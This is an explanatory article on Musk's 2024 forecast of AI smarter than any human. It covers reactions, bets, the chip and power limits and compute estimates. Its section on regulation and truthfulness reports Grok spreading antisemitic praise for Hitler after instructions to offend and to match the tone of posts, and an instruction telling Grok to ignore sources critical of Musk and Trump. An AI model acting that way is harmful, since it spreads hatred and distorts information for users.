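# Elon Musk's April 2024 interview with Nicolai Tangen and its forecast of AI smarter than any human

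## What did Musk say about AI in the interview?

On 8 April 2024 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, gave a live audio interview to Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund. Early in the conversation Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025 and would exceed all humans together in about five years. He worded each guess in two different ways during the interview, and the differences affect how to judge whether he was right.

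### The setting

Tangen, a former London hedge-fund manager, took charge in 2020 of Norges Bank Investment Management, the arm of Norway's central bank that invests the country's oil and gas revenues. It managed around $1.6 trillion at the time of the interview. In 2022 he launched a podcast, *In Good Company*, because he thought Norwegians should hear from the people who run the companies they partly own. Fortune (2024) reported that he opens each episode by stating the size of the fund's stake in the guest's company. The fund was among Tesla's biggest shareholders, according to a Reuters story published by KSL, *Tesla's Musk predicts AI will be smarter than the smartest human*. A Wall Street Journal profile that ran in To Vima reported that Musk resisted the invitation for months, and that Tangen opened an account on X, Musk's social network, for the occasion.

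Musk and Tangen talked over Spaces, X's live audio feature. Musk began by remarking how well it worked, but minutes later the sound started cutting out repeatedly. The cause could have been X or either man's internet connection, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Talk With $1.6 Trillion Fund CEO on X Repeatedly Cuts Out* (2024). Norges Bank Investment Management also published the recording as a podcast episode, *Elon Musk* (2024).

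Musk had his own AI company when he gave the interview. He co-founded OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2015 and left in 2018. In 2023 he founded xAI. *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'* (McBride and Metz, 2023) reports that he described xAI that July as "definitely in competition" with OpenAI and as an attempt to understand the universe. Its main product is Grok, a chatbot much like ChatGPT that people can use inside X. The models behind the chatbot are also called Grok. xAI has since become part of SpaceX and is now called SpaceXAI. At the time of the interview, Musk was trying to raise billions of dollars for xAI at a valuation of $18 billion, according to the Financial Times report in The Irish Times (2024). That doesn't make his guesses wrong, but it gave him a reason to want investors to think that AI will soon be very powerful.

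### Smarter than any one human

Tangen's first question about AI was where the race stood. Musk replied that AI was the fastest-advancing technology he had ever seen, with the hardware devoted to it growing at least tenfold a year and "many, many software breakthroughs" as well. He then made his first forecast, guessing that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". This wording follows the careful transcription in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, an open letter to Musk in which the AI critic Gary Marcus offered to bet against the forecast. A machine-made transcript of a reposted clip, Metacast's *Elon Musk TROLLS Interviewer!!!* (2024), has "smaller" instead of "smarter".

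"Next year" was 2025, so on this wording the forecast fell due around 31 December 2025.

Musk gave the second wording some minutes later, when Tangen asked when we would see proper AGI, or artificial general intelligence. *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* (Bergmann and Downie, 2024) describes AGI as a system that can match or exceed human cognitive abilities across any task, but adds that academics have not agreed on what would qualify. Musk answered that if AGI means "smarter than the smartest human, I think it's probably next year, within two years".

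"Next year" meant 2025, but two years from the interview extended Musk's deadline to April 2026. Reuters wrote that Musk expected AI smarter than any human probably by next year, or by 2026. Windows Central gave the end of 2026, about eight months after Musk's deadline.

"Smarter than any one human" and "smarter than the smartest human" could mean different things, because intelligence isn't a single quantity like height. People are good at different things, and the best mathematician is unlikely to be the best surgeon or the best novelist. "Smarter than any one human" could mean that AI beats each person at whatever that person does best. The Financial Times explained AGI in roughly this way, as AI that can beat the most capable individuals in any domain. "Smarter than the smartest human" could mean something easier, such as beating one very gifted person who, like everyone else, is mediocre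 at plenty of things. Musk didn't say which he meant, or which tasks he would use for the comparison.

This seems to be Musk's usual definition. Molla, in *Musk says Tesla will be one of first companies to reach AGI*, calls AGI a "squishy term" and notes that Musk typically uses it for technology smarter than the smartest human. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed that an AI should at least match the median adult in each of ten mental faculties, including long-term memory and the ability to learn from experience, as Fortune (2026) reported. The median adult is a far lower standard than the smartest human, but DeepMind's test requires an AI to meet it in every faculty, while Musk's definition doesn't specify whether gaps are allowed. A model with excellent mathematical ability but very poor long-term memory would fail DeepMind's test, and it might or might not pass Musk's, depending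 on how much weight one gives to mathematics.

### Exceeding all humans together

Musk made the second forecast right after the first. In Marcus's transcription, he thought that "the total amount of sort of sentient compute of AI" would "probably exceed all humans in 5 years". In his later answer about AGI, he described a further big leap, from AI smarter than the smartest human to AI smarter than what he called the machine-augmented human collective, meaning all humans working together with the help of computers. DailyAI understood him the same way. He put this leap about five years off too, so both versions of the forecast point to around April 2029.

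The wordings differ much more here. The first compares the total computing done by AI hardware with the total done by human brains. That could come true simply because companies had built enough data centers, even if no AI in them could do the work of a good scientist. The word "sentient" is a problem because it normally means able to feel, and there is no agreed way to measure that in a machine, let alone add it up. Marcus wrote that he didn't really understand this forecast and asked, "What is sentient compute?" Musk may have meant only something like "thinking".

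The second version compares ability, and it sets a very demanding standard. Eight billion people working together would include laboratories, companies and governments, whose specialization lets a group do what none of its members could do alone. They would also have computers, but Musk didn't say whether those computers would run AI models. If they did, AI would have to outdo people who are themselves using AI, which comes close to claiming that people would have nothing left to add. If he meant ordinary computers and software, the standard is lower.

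Musk began to explain how one might check the forecast. He suggested that one way was to estimate the ratio of digital to biological compute, where the biological part is all the human brains that are thinking. That would suit the first version better than the second, since you can't tell from a ratio of computing power who would win a contest. But the line seems to have failed in mid-sentence, and when the sound came back Tangen moved on to regulation.

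### The reasoning behind the guesses

Musk's argument for the forecast, as far as he gave one, was an extrapolation. He said that hardware was growing very fast and software was improving along with it, and that "if you look at that curve it looks insane". When Tangen asked what the race was really about, Musk added that many of the smartest people, including some who would once have gone into physics, were now going into AI.

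All of this supports the claim that AI would get much better quickly, but it doesn't establish a date. That would require an estimate of how much computing power and how many software breakthroughs it takes to be smarter than a person, and Musk offered neither. The digital-to-biological ratio might have supplied the missing step for the second forecast if he had finished the thought and put numbers on it. He also didn't tell Tangen why his date had changed. The Irish Times noted that he had predicted "full" AGI by 2029 a year earlier.

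Some reports presented the first forecast as conditional. The Irish Times reported that it would hold only if supplies of electricity and hardware kept up, and Ars Technica's story, reposted as Creative Collaboration's *Elon Musk* (2024), called it a prediction "with an asterisk". Musk did talk about shortages of chips, electrical equipment and power, and about running out of text to train on, but he was answering Tangen's next question, about what the race depended on. He didn't say that his date depended on any of these, and he left the shortages out when he later restated the forecast. So it isn't obvious that a shortage would excuse the forecast if it turned out to be wrong.

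Musk presented the forecast as a guess, saying "my guess", "probably" and "I think" throughout these passages, so it would be unfair to treat it as a promise. But he attached no probability, so "probably" could have meant 55% or 95%. He also named no test, so two people could agree on everything AI can do on the due date and still disagree about whether the forecast had come true.

### Regulation and truthfulness

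When asked about regulation, Musk said that AI probably needed some sort of safety authority, as aircraft, cars and medicines have, but that it was probably moving too fast for any agency to keep up. This was milder than his position the year before, when he joined a call for an immediate pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

In a July 2026 interview with The Economist, Musk proposed that leading AI companies get a week or two to test each other's new models before release. "Competitors can keep each other honest", he argued, whereas a government official without deep technical knowledge would struggle to judge whether a model was safe (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). He wanted Chinese labs to take part as well, with warnings going to both Washington and Beijing, according to The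 Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*. Governments would step in only if a company ignored a serious danger, though he agreed that they should have the power to limit a release. He based the proposal on the American film industry, which rates its own movies (The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026)).

Musk's proposal relies on rival companies to raise concerns about each other's AI, which is quite different from how aircraft are regulated. An aviation authority examines a new airliner itself, without waiting for a competing manufacturer to complain, and can keep it on the ground. Musk argues that rivals have both the expertise and the motive to find faults. That is true, but they also have a motive to delay a competitor's launch, or to go easy on each other so that everyone's launch goes smoothly. xAI would also start at a disadvantage because,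 as Quiroz-Gutierrez notes, it doesn't belong to the Frontier Model Forum, through which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others already share information about threats.

Musk's main point about safety was that developers must train AI to be as truthful as possible. He said making it politically correct instead could be very dangerous. His example was Gemini, Google's AI model, which he said had refused to produce a picture of George Washington as a white man because Google had programmed it to insist on diversity. He thought this fairly harmless in an image generator, but said an AI with immense power might decide that there were too many of one kind of person and kill people until the numbers came out right. Tangen asked whether Google wouldn't fix this in the next version. Musk replied that Google would make the problem less obvious, but it would still be there. He returned to the point unprompted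 a minute or two later.

The argument rests on a reasonable worry that a powerful system given a crude goal may pursue it in ways nobody wanted. But truthfulness doesn't obviously fix a bad goal, since an AI could be perfectly honest about the world and its own plans and still do terrible things. The argument also assumes that developers can make a model truthful when they try, and xAI's own record casts some doubt on that.

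In February 2025, users found that someone had instructed Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, xAI's chief engineer, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and said that Musk was not involved. Users could point out the line because xAI lets them read Grok's instructions, and the company removed it once they did.

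A much worse incident came in July, when Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler for 16 hours, at one point calling itself "MechaHitler". In its apology, xAI blamed an update that had mistakenly brought back old instructions. One told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. xAI said that together these led Grok to set aside its core values to be engaging and to echo hatred already in the thread (Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025)).

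The apology also restated the company's aim of "helpful and truthful responses" and described the fault as independent of the underlying language model, according to the text in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). Within about a day, Musk gave a rather different account. He posted that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both political extremes, and that hours of work on the instructions hadn't solved the problem because of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (Maginative (2025)). If he was right, the bad update was not the only cause.

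The episode partly supports what Musk told Tangen, since a sentence or two about political attitudes had unintended effects. But the sentence pushed against political correctness, and the result was no more truthful. Tangen's hunch also gets some support, because xAI found and removed the offending lines within days. It is harder to know whether subtler faults remained, as Musk predicted for Gemini. Musk hasn't changed his mind about the principle, and told The Economist in 2026 that the most important thing for AI safety is for AI to be "maximally truth-seeking" and curious.

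Musk told Tangen that he had no particular insight into what China's AI developers were doing but was confident they would not be far behind the West. Much of the rest of the conversation was about electric cars, settling Mars and running X.

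## How did people respond at the time?

The press mostly reported the forecast as news, but Musk had posted nearly the same dates on X about four weeks earlier. He had been predicting since at least 2020 that AI would become smarter than people, and he had changed the date several times.

### Musk's earlier dates

In a 2020 interview carried by The Irish Times, Musk said that AI would be "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years, or by about mid-2025. He thought things would then get "unstable or weird", though not necessarily disastrous. The Independent, which credits the interview to The New York Times, also took him to mean 2025.

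Two years later he was more cautious, telling Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029 (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022, *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*). In July 2023, hours after announcing xAI, he told two members of Congress that he would be surprised if "digital superintelligence" didn't exist in five or six years, which still pointed to 2028 or 2029. He defined it as AI that is "smarter than any human, at anything", and said that being smarter than all humans combined was a higher bar (Fox Business, *Elon Musk says 'digital superintelligence' could exist in 5–6 years*).

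After that, Musk's predicted date quickly moved earlier. In November 2023 the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin asked him how soon AGI would come, and reminded him that he had admitted to overstating how fast things happen. Musk answered that in less than three years AI would be able to write a novel as good as J. K. Rowling's, discover new physics or invent new technology. Later in the conversation, which Rev (2023) transcribed, he described himself as "naturally optimistic about time scales" and said it was fair to call him late, "but I always deliver in the end".

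In March 2024, Musk posted a reply to a clip from Joe Rogan's podcast in which the futurist Ray Kurzweil repeated a prediction he first made in 1999, that AI would match any person by 2029. Kurzweil remarked that people now considered him conservative. INQUIRER.net quoted Musk's reply: "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year." Musk added that by 2029 it would probably be smarter than all humans combined.

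The interview with Tangen added very little. If anything, "within two years" gave Musk a few months more than the post had. He had already brought the date forward by about three years between July 2023 and March 2024, while he was running xAI. He may have learned things there that made him more optimistic, but he also had a new product to promote, and his forecasts alone don't show why he changed the date.

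### What the press made of it

Reuters and the Financial Times both led with the first forecast. The Reuters story, as published by KSL, also covered Grok's need for chips, Chinese carmakers and a strike against Tesla in Sweden, but didn't mention Musk's record with deadlines. The Financial Times story, reprinted in The Irish Times, pointed out that he had not yet delivered self-driving Teslas or landed a rocket on Mars.

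Morris (2024) was blunter in Fortune's *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, writing that Musk's forecasts are "often premature", especially for products he is trying to sell. Besides self-driving cars, Morris mentioned the Cybertruck, which came out more than two years late, and flights to Mars, which Musk had first promised by 2024 and had since postponed to 2029.

Morris and the Financial Times both compared the new date with Musk's earlier prediction of 2029. Rella (2024), in *Elon Musk Says AI Technology Will Be Smarter Than 'Any Human'*, cited his 2023 estimate of five or six years. None of the three mentioned the March post, so their readers would have thought Musk had just changed his mind.

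Ars Technica asked two outside experts about the prediction. One of them, Grady Booch, best known for his work on software architecture, called it "batshit crazy" and said that Musk had a "profoundly bad record at predicting anything associated with AI". He gave the example of Musk's 2016 promise that Teslas would ship with full self-driving at level 5, meaning that they could drive themselves anywhere.

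Musk's record is a good reason to distrust his dates, but some of it is more relevant to the AI forecast than the rest. The Cybertruck and the Mars flights were projects of his own companies, and a boss may announce an ambitious deadline partly to make people work faster. The AI forecast was about a whole industry, most of which he doesn't run. His self-driving predictions are the closest comparison because they were also forecasts of what AI would be able to do, and they had been wrong for years.

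Booch also rejected the question of when AI will surpass humans, because he thought its terms were too ambiguous. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, similarly objected that intelligence is "not a single value" on which one can compare people and machines. But she did expect powerful men, particularly those with investments in AI, to *declare* that AI was smarter than humans, and the end of 2025 sounded about right to her.

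### The $10 million bet

Gary Marcus offered on X to bet Musk $1 million that AI smarter than the smartest individual humans would not arrive by the end of 2025. Moments later Damion Hankejh, an investor who runs ingk.com, offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Marcus proposed the larger bet to Musk in an open letter the day after the interview.

Musk didn't answer, and his representatives didn't reply when The Wall Street Journal asked about the bet. One of Marcus's readers set up a prediction market, a site where people trade on how likely an event is. A few days later, Marcus reported that 93%, including himself, thought Musk wouldn't accept. That figure doesn't measure how likely Musk's forecast was to be wrong.

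Musk had ignored a similar offer before. When he gave the 2029 date in 2022, Marcus offered him $100,000 at even stakes, and Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer, matched it. Others joined in until the pool reached $500,000. That bet had five tests, which Marcus wrote with the computer scientist Ernest Davis:

- follow the plot and characters of a film
- do the same for a novel
- cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
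- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

Musk would win the bet if AI passed any three of five tests by 2029. Scott Alexander looked up how users of Metaculus, a forecasting site, rated the tests, and concluded in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* (2022) that Musk would probably win. He wrote that someone with a spare $500,000 could expect to make money by taking Musk's side.

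Musk may have believed his own forecast and still stayed silent about the bet in 2024, because $10 million is a tiny part of his fortune and losing would have been embarrassing. The new offer also lacked the clear tests of the old one, as readers commenting on Marcus's letter noticed at once. One wrote that without an objective test the bet was "effectively meaningless". Another expected that by the end of 2025 there would be "halfway reasonable people making halfway reasonable arguments" that AGI had arrived, and wondered how anyone would settle the bet.

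### Would one counterexample be enough?

In his follow-up, Marcus took Musk to mean that AI would be able to do any intellectual work that any human can do. To win the bet, he and Hankejh would need only one intellectual task that the best humans could do and AI could not. He thought there were probably hundreds of these, and maybe millions.

He listed 14 tasks that he doubted AI would manage by the end of 2025. Seven of them are physical:

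- drive a car reliably in a new place, even with oddities such as hand-lettered signs
- drive off-road without maps, across streams and around fallen trees
- learn to ride a mountain bike on forest trails
- clean unfamiliar houses
- make coffee or breakfast in a random kitchen
- babysit in an unfamiliar home and keep the children safe
- look after the physical and psychological needs of an elderly or infirm person

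Four are mental tasks that he counted as things ordinary people do, though the last is really a lawyer's job:

- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it
- follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarize it without spoilers or inventions
- write engaging biographies and obituaries without obvious fabrications
- write persuasive legal briefs without making up cases

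The other three are things that only exceptional people do, and only occasionally:

- write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
- write screenplays good enough for an Oscar
- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize

Marcus conceded that AI might manage some of these in time, but not all of them.

Musk's earlier statements give this reading considerable support. In 2023 he twice used the phrase "at anything" when describing AI smarter than any human, and the examples he gave Sorkin, a first-rate novel and new physics, are close to two of Marcus's three exceptional tasks. Marcus didn't cite either occasion. He relied on what he called slightly clearer wording in March on Rogan's show, apparently meaning Musk's post about the Kurzweil clip.

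But Musk didn't say "at anything" to Tangen, and his words also allow an easier test, which compares the AI with one person at a time. No person can do everything on the list. Suppose an AI were the second best in the world at every kind of intellectual work. Some specialist would beat it at each task, so Marcus would win his bet. Yet the AI would be far more capable than anyone who has ever lived, and it would be odd to deny that it was smarter than any one human.

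Marcus's test compares AI with all of humanity's best specialists at once. That is close to Musk's second forecast, which compared AI with all humans together and which he placed more than three years later. If Musk had meant the first forecast so strictly, it would be harder to explain the gap between the two dates.

One commenter pointed out that "any individual human" is a very low bar if it includes people with severe mental disabilities. In a reply, someone who seems to be Marcus agreed that there was no point in betting on that version and denied that Musk had meant it. The most sensible reading is probably that AI would have to outdo very able people across most intellectual work, with a few gaps allowed, though nobody agreed on how many.

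The physical tasks are a weaker part of the case. Marcus said the bet was about intellectual work, and a machine could fail to ride a mountain bike because its legs were bad. He later made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, about what AI could do by the end of 2027. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus explained that they drew on his earlier lists but didn't want the result to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware. The four ordinary mental tasks and the three exceptional ones are a much fairer test of Musk's forecast.

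### Support for Musk, and other people's dates

Musk had supporters. "Elon is right," Yigit Ihlamur, who founded the AI investment firm Vela Partners, told PYMNTS in *Elon Musk Predicts AI Will Surpass Human Intelligence by 2026, Sparking Debate*. Ihlamur pointed to AI agents, programs that plan and carry out a task in several steps and then check their own work. He said they were slow and expensive but worked very well in some narrow settings, and he agreed with Musk that they would get cheaper, faster and easier to build. He also said that AI would be smarter than people in more areas, "but not all areas", which makes him a doubter on Marcus's reading.

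Flavio Villanustre of LexisNexis Risk Solutions told the same outlet that whether the forecast was right depended on how intelligence is defined. If intelligence means remembering what one has learned and using it in new situations, he thought AI was already better than almost everyone. If it also requires self-awareness, he thought AI was no closer than it was 50 years ago and very unlikely to get there within a decade.

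Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected on more technical grounds. The day after the interview, he told an audience in London that machines would eventually surpass human intelligence but "certainly not next year like our friend Elon has said". He argued that AI still couldn't reason, plan, remember things persistently or understand the physical world. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, learn mostly from text, and he estimated that a four-year-old has seen 50 times more data than the largest of these models. He therefore called them "a dead end" on the way to human-level AI and promoted a different design that would learn from video and sensors (The Next Web's *Meta's AI chief* (2024)).

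The 50-fold figure is less decisive than it sounds, because much of what a child sees is repetitive, and children born blind grow up intelligent with far less visual data. LeCun kept up his criticism in June, listing "AGI next year" among Musk's "blatantly false predictions", along with the million robotaxis Musk had promised by 2020. Musk responded with a meme mocking LeCun's posts, according to Shibu in *Meta's AI Chief Is in the Middle of a Public Clash*.

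Most other forecasts from around that time were later than Musk's. In his notes on AI timelines, Glenn Lockwood cites two of the later ones, one from a statement by OpenAI and the other from a CNBC headline about the head of Baidu, the Chinese search company.

| Who | Milestone | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Smarter than any one human | End of 2025, or by April 2026 | Marcus |
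| Ben Goertzel, AI researcher | AGI | Three years, so 2027 | The Next Web |
| Ray Kurzweil | Matches any person | 2029 | INQUIRER.net |
| Jensen Huang, head of Nvidia | AGI | Within five years, so by 2029 | The Next Web |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | AGI | Possibly by 2030 | The Irish Times |
| OpenAI, in May 2023 | Superintelligence | Possibly within ten years, so by 2033 | Lockwood |
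| Head of Baidu | Smarter than humans | Ten years, so about 2034 | Lockwood |

These dates are forecasts for different levels of AI. Matching any person is easier than being smarter than the smartest one, and superintelligence usually means something well beyond either. LeCun didn't accept the term AGI, because he thinks human intelligence is "nowhere near general".

Researchers as a group expected a longer wait. In January 2024, Katja Grace and colleagues published a survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Together, the respondents gave a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that machines could outperform humans at every possible task without help. Musk thought AI would probably be smarter than any human before 2027, but the survey's milestone was stricter because it included physical tasks such as mountain biking.

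## Were chips and electricity the limits he said they were?

Electricity became a serious obstacle to building AI data centers, much as Musk told Tangen it would. But he expected each shortage to end as the next began, and the chip shortage never ended. He also greatly overestimated how fast AI hardware was growing, which matters for the second forecast because one version of it was about hardware.

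### The order Musk expected

Musk said that AI companies couldn't get enough Nvidia chips in 2023. He said the shortage was shifting to power transformers in 2024 and would shift to electricity within one to three years.

Chips limit AI most directly. Training a model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, so a company with fewer chips has to train for longer or build a smaller model. People often count computing power in H100s, after the Nvidia chip that companies used most for training large models in 2024. One H100 does roughly 10^15 (a million billion) operations per second, usually abbreviated as FLOP/s.

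The grid carries power at a much higher voltage than a data center can use, and power transformers lower it. Without them, a company with thousands of chips and a power line at the gate couldn't switch anything on. Musk joked that AI needed "transformers for transformers", because the design behind most language models is also called a transformer. More transformers won't make up for a shortage of power plants or lines.

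Musk's own company, xAI, didn't fit this sequence even at the time. In Metacast's transcript, he says it was still trying to get enough chips online to finish training Grok 2.

### Chips stayed scarce

An AI chip needs logic circuits to do the arithmetic, fast memory to feed them data, and advanced packaging to join the two closely together. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that does most of this packaging, then expanded its capacity, and memory ran short instead. Epoch expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, one of only three big memory suppliers.

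Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and fast memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its most advanced logic chips. They can get more logic chips by outbidding phone makers, but they already buy nearly all the fast memory, so to get more of it they have to wait for new factories.

Musk seems to agree about memory. In February 2026 he called it his "biggest concern" about chip supply, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That shows working chips were scarce, though an electricity shortage would also push up rental prices.

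### Transformers, turbines and the grid

Musk was still complaining about electrical transformers in his interview with Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison (2026), nearly two years after he spoke to Tangen, so that shortage apparently didn't pass quickly either. But he spent more time on the grid and on generators.

Musk said a utility takes a year just to study a request for a large connection. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) also lists grid capacity among the constraints tightening in the United States, along with permitting rules and political opposition.

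A company can avoid the wait by building its own power plant, as xAI did for Colossus 2, its second data center in Memphis, Tennessee. Musk said xAI linked together "a whole bunch of turbines", which burn natural gas. It then had permit trouble in Tennessee, so it put the plant a few miles away in Mississippi and ran high-voltage lines back across the state line.

Other companies can't easily copy this, because turbine makers are sold out through 2030, according to Musk. He traced the delay to the blades and vanes inside the turbines, which only three companies in the world cast.

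He also said that a site with 330,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips needs about a gigawatt of generating capacity. That is 3,000 watts per chip, while the chip itself draws about 1,400. The rest covers networking, other computers, cooling on the hottest day of the year and spare generators for when some are under repair. His figure is plausible, since Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* suggests that a data center draws roughly twice as much power as its chips.

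Most of this is Musk's own account, and he had a reason to make power on Earth sound scarce. He was promoting a plan for SpaceX to put data centers in orbit, where solar panels work around the clock, and he predicted that space would be the cheapest place for AI within three years. But he does seem to believe in the shortage. Fortune reported that Tesla was in talks to buy $2.9 billion of solar equipment from Chinese suppliers.

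### Was electricity the main limit by 2026?

At Davos in January 2026, Musk said that "the limiting factor for AI is electrical power" and that "very soon, we'll be producing more chips than we can power" (Business Today's *Davos 2026* (2026)). If he was right, unused chips should be accumulating because there isn't enough electricity to run them.

There's little sign of a power shortage up to the end of 2025. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that it took about three months to install new hardware and start earning money from it, and by late 2025 this took weeks. OpenAI roughly tripled the power capacity of the data centers it uses in both 2024 and 2025, from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts over the two years. Epoch AI estimates that only about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running, but it got the lower number by assuming a one-quarter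 delay between sale and use, so the gap isn't evidence of a power shortage. CoreWeave and OpenAI may also have secured their electricity earlier than most companies.

Mowshowitz called flat electricity output a policy choice rather than a fact of nature, and said that regulation and economics explain why the United States doesn't build more. Patel told Musk that energy is only 10–15% of the total cost of a data center. If the price of power doubled, the data center would cost only 10–15% more, and most companies would pay that rather than leave expensive chips idle. Musk answered that you can't buy a turbine that nobody has made yet. That's a good answer for the next few years, but high prices also make alternatives worthwhile that would normally cost too much, such as solar panels with large batteries.

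Musk's case is stronger over the longer term. Patel put the world's AI computing at 20 to 25 gigawatts, while the United States uses about 500 gigawatts on average. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled each year while its electricity use tripled. If the whole industry's efficiency improves at that rate and its computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, its electricity use will nearly double annually and exceed current US use in about five years. Something would have to slow that growth first, and it could well be the electricity supply.

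Money could also be a limit, though Musk left it out of his list. Epoch says that spending on AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output. The leading AI companies have been growing faster than the industry partly by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch calculates that once these companies have most of the chips, total spending would have to more than double each year for them to quadruple their computing power annually.

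xAI is an odd case. Epoch estimates that it had the least computing power of five leading developers at the end of 2025 (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026)). Yet in 2026 it agreed to rent out all of Colossus 1, its first Memphis data center, and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. It's hard to believe that a lack of chips or power was what held Grok back most if xAI could spare that much.

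### Running out of text

Musk also told Tangen that AI developers would run out of training data. Language models learn from text divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. All the books ever written would fit, compressed, on one hard drive, he said, and they contain too few tokens for the largest models. More chips help less when there is no new text, because a model gains little from training on the same text many times.

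Musk expected developers to turn to synthetic data, which AI generates, and to real-world video. He said Tesla had far more of that video than anyone else.

He was largely right about synthetic data. One common method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, a program marks the answers, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. xAI used it on a large scale for Grok 3. In February 2026 Musk told Patel that most of the computing in training already went into running models for purposes like this. The method works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, so it helps less with writing a good novel.

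Developers kept finding uses for more computing power despite the shortage of text. Epoch AI estimates that the amount used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Tesla's video of roads should help train a car or a robot, but a chatbot would learn little about law or algebra from it.

### Did AI hardware grow tenfold a year?

Musk's lower figure for the growth of AI hardware was tenfold a year, and he thought the real pace might be tenfold every six to nine months. AI hardware has not grown even tenfold in any year Epoch AI has measured. Quarterly sales of computing power grew about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after ChatGPT came out, and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026)).

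Over the 21 months from the end of March 2024 to the end of 2025, tenfold growth every nine months would have multiplied quarterly sales by about 215, and tenfold growth every year would have multiplied them by 56. At 2.5-fold a year, they grow only about fivefold.

The total stock of chips grew a little faster than sales, because companies had bought so few before 2024. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 2.5 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of March 2024 and about 20 million by the end of 2025, an eightfold increase. If the total had grown tenfold a year, it would have reached 140 million.

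Musk may have been thinking of the largest single machines, or of his own. But *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, which is also about 2.5-fold a year. xAI came closer to his figure, which a new company can do because it starts from almost nothing. It went from about 20,000 H100s for training Grok 2 to about 615,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or roughly sevenfold a year if those 20,000 were most of what it had.

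### Grok 2 and Grok 3

Musk told Tangen he hoped to finish training Grok 2 in May 2024 on about 20,000 H100s, and thought it should be better than GPT-4. He said Grok 3 would need 100,000 H100s working together and should match "GPT-5 or beyond", though GPT-5 didn't exist yet.

Grok 2 came out in August 2024. Musk had posted in July that xAI had trained it on 24,000 H100s rented from Oracle and was fine-tuning it and fixing bugs. The training itself may therefore have finished close to his target. In its release announcement, xAI reported that an early version ranked above GPT-4 Turbo, an improved GPT-4, on a public leaderboard where people vote on unlabeled answers. By then OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-4o.

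xAI got the hardware for Grok 3 quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in early September 2024 and 200,000 in mid-February 2025, when xAI released the model. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, xAI reported a score of 93% for Grok 3 when it took the most common of 64 answers to each problem. OpenAI later reported 95% for GPT-5 without that method. Grok 3 came fairly close to GPT-5 on this contest six months earlier, but it needed many more attempts, and a single math contest on which both models scored above 90% can't establish which was better overall.

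These plans turned out much better than his claim about the industry. He had direct control over them, and they were due within months.

### How many chips equal eight billion brains?

Without the word "sentient", the "sentient compute" version of the second forecast is a comparison of computing power, and one can at least try to check it.

In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s of computing power is more likely than not enough to do what a human brain does, given the right software. One H100 chip provides about that much, so matching 8 billion people would take about 8 billion H100s.

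Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to 12.6 million H100-equivalents sold by mid-2025, and its *Data Insights* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the following year. That makes about 33 million in mid-2026, so the stock has to grow another 240-fold. At 2.5-fold a year, this takes about six years.

The brain estimate is very uncertain, and Carlsmith considered figures a hundred times lower and higher. Each hundredfold change moves the date by about five years at the current rate of growth, or two years if growth is tenfold a year.

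| Computing power of one brain | H100s needed | Parity at 2.5-fold a year | Parity at tenfold a year | Parity at tenfold every nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 80 million | Mid-2027 | Late 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 8 billion | Mid-2032 | Late 2028 | Spring 2028 |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 800 billion | Mid-2037 | Late 2030 | Autumn 2029 |

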